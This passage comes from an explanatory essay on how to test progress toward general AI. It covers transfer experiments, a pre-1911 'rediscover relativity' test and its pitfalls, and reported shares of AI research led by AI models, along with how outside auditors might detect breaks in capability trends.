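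Researchers could test transfer directly by training a model further on one subject, such as chemistry, and comparing it with an otherwise identical model on subjects that the extra training left out. Improvement in those subjects would be a sign of generality. If the gains stayed within chemistry every time, even with larger models, that would count against progress however strong the general factor was.

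### Rediscovering relativity

Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. The 1911 cutoff would make it impossible for the system to practice on the answer.

Mentat's *The Einstein test*, an unsigned web page, describes an easier version. The training material stops before 1905, the tester supplies the puzzling experimental results of the period, and the goal is to arrive at special relativity. The page mentions that a hobbyist has tried it.

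The test is whether AI can form a new theory, which Hassabis distinguishes from solving a problem that someone else has posed. According to heise online, he says AI must produce groundbreaking conjectures as well as solve equations and conjectures. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not meet this standard, because Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859.

A fair version of this test would be difficult to run. Old books often survive in later editions, whose introductions and notes could reveal the answer. There is also far less text from before 1911 than on the modern internet, so a system might fail because it had too little training data. Astronomers already knew in 1911 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, but a prompt that pointed this out and asked for a new theory of gravity would do part of Einstein's work for the system.

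The tester also knows the answer, which makes it easy to see success where there is none. If a system produced 10,000 theories, one of them might resemble relativity by luck. The system should therefore have to choose one theory and defend it before anyone checks whether relativity is among them.

A success under these conditions would be strong evidence that the system can solve new problems with little practice. It would be weaker evidence of breadth, since a system could excel at physics and be unable to manage a calendar. It would also be little evidence that the system retains what it learns, unless the system had to build on its own work over months.

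We would learn much less from a failure. Almost no one alive in 1911 discovered general relativity, so a system could also fail to discover it and still have the abilities of a well-educated adult. Legg lists developing new scientific theories as an ability of full AGI, not minimal AGI.

A graded version would be more useful. Researchers could use many cutoff dates and choose discoveries that at least two people made independently, such as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace's discovery of natural selection. The score would be the share of these discoveries that the system made. If newer training methods kept raising scores on ordinary tests but never raised this share when applied to the same pre-cutoff texts, that would count against progress towards a system that can originate ideas.

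### AI that does AI research

Developers already report how much of their own research is done by AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

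An independent check was less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two research papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, though, and newer models have come out since.

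The company figures and the independent check measure different things. If much of the work at a company is running experiments and fixing code, a model can lead a quarter of the company's work and still be unable to decide what a result means. An index of work led by AI therefore also needs to include how often qualified people outside the company accept the results.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) suggest judging a new model from the outside by its effect on AI progress. They would measure progress, establish the usual trend and check whether the model breaks it. Companies would then share a threshold that outsiders could audit, instead of relying on private tests and definitions.

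The Epoch Capabilities Index could be used to measure progress, but a break in its trend would take time to detect. The index rises by about 14 points a year. If that rate doubled, the leading score would be about 7 points above the old trend after six months. That gap is only as wide as the 90% interval around a single recent model's score.

A break in the trend would not show what caused it either. The index already sped up in 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, when AI did far less of the research. AI could also take over most of the research without changing the trend, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. An auditor would therefore need to know how many people, how much computing power and how much AI labour went into each advance.

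AI research, like chess, could also turn out not to require general intelligence. Much of it consists of writing code and checking a score, the kind of work developers find easiest to train models on. An AI that automated this work might greatly speed up AI progress and still be narrow. Researchers could test for transfer by giving the same system an unpublished question from a field its developer had not prepared it for, such as soil biology, and having specialists judge the answer. They could test for retention by giving it a second question a month later and checking whether it avoided its earlier mistakes.

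Two results would be evidence against progress toward general intelligence. If AI led a growing share of research but each advance still needed as many people and as much computing power, the share would measure AI's activity rather than its ability. If advances did need fewer people and less computing power but the systems kept failing at tasks outside AI research, that would be evidence of a powerful method specialized for that field.
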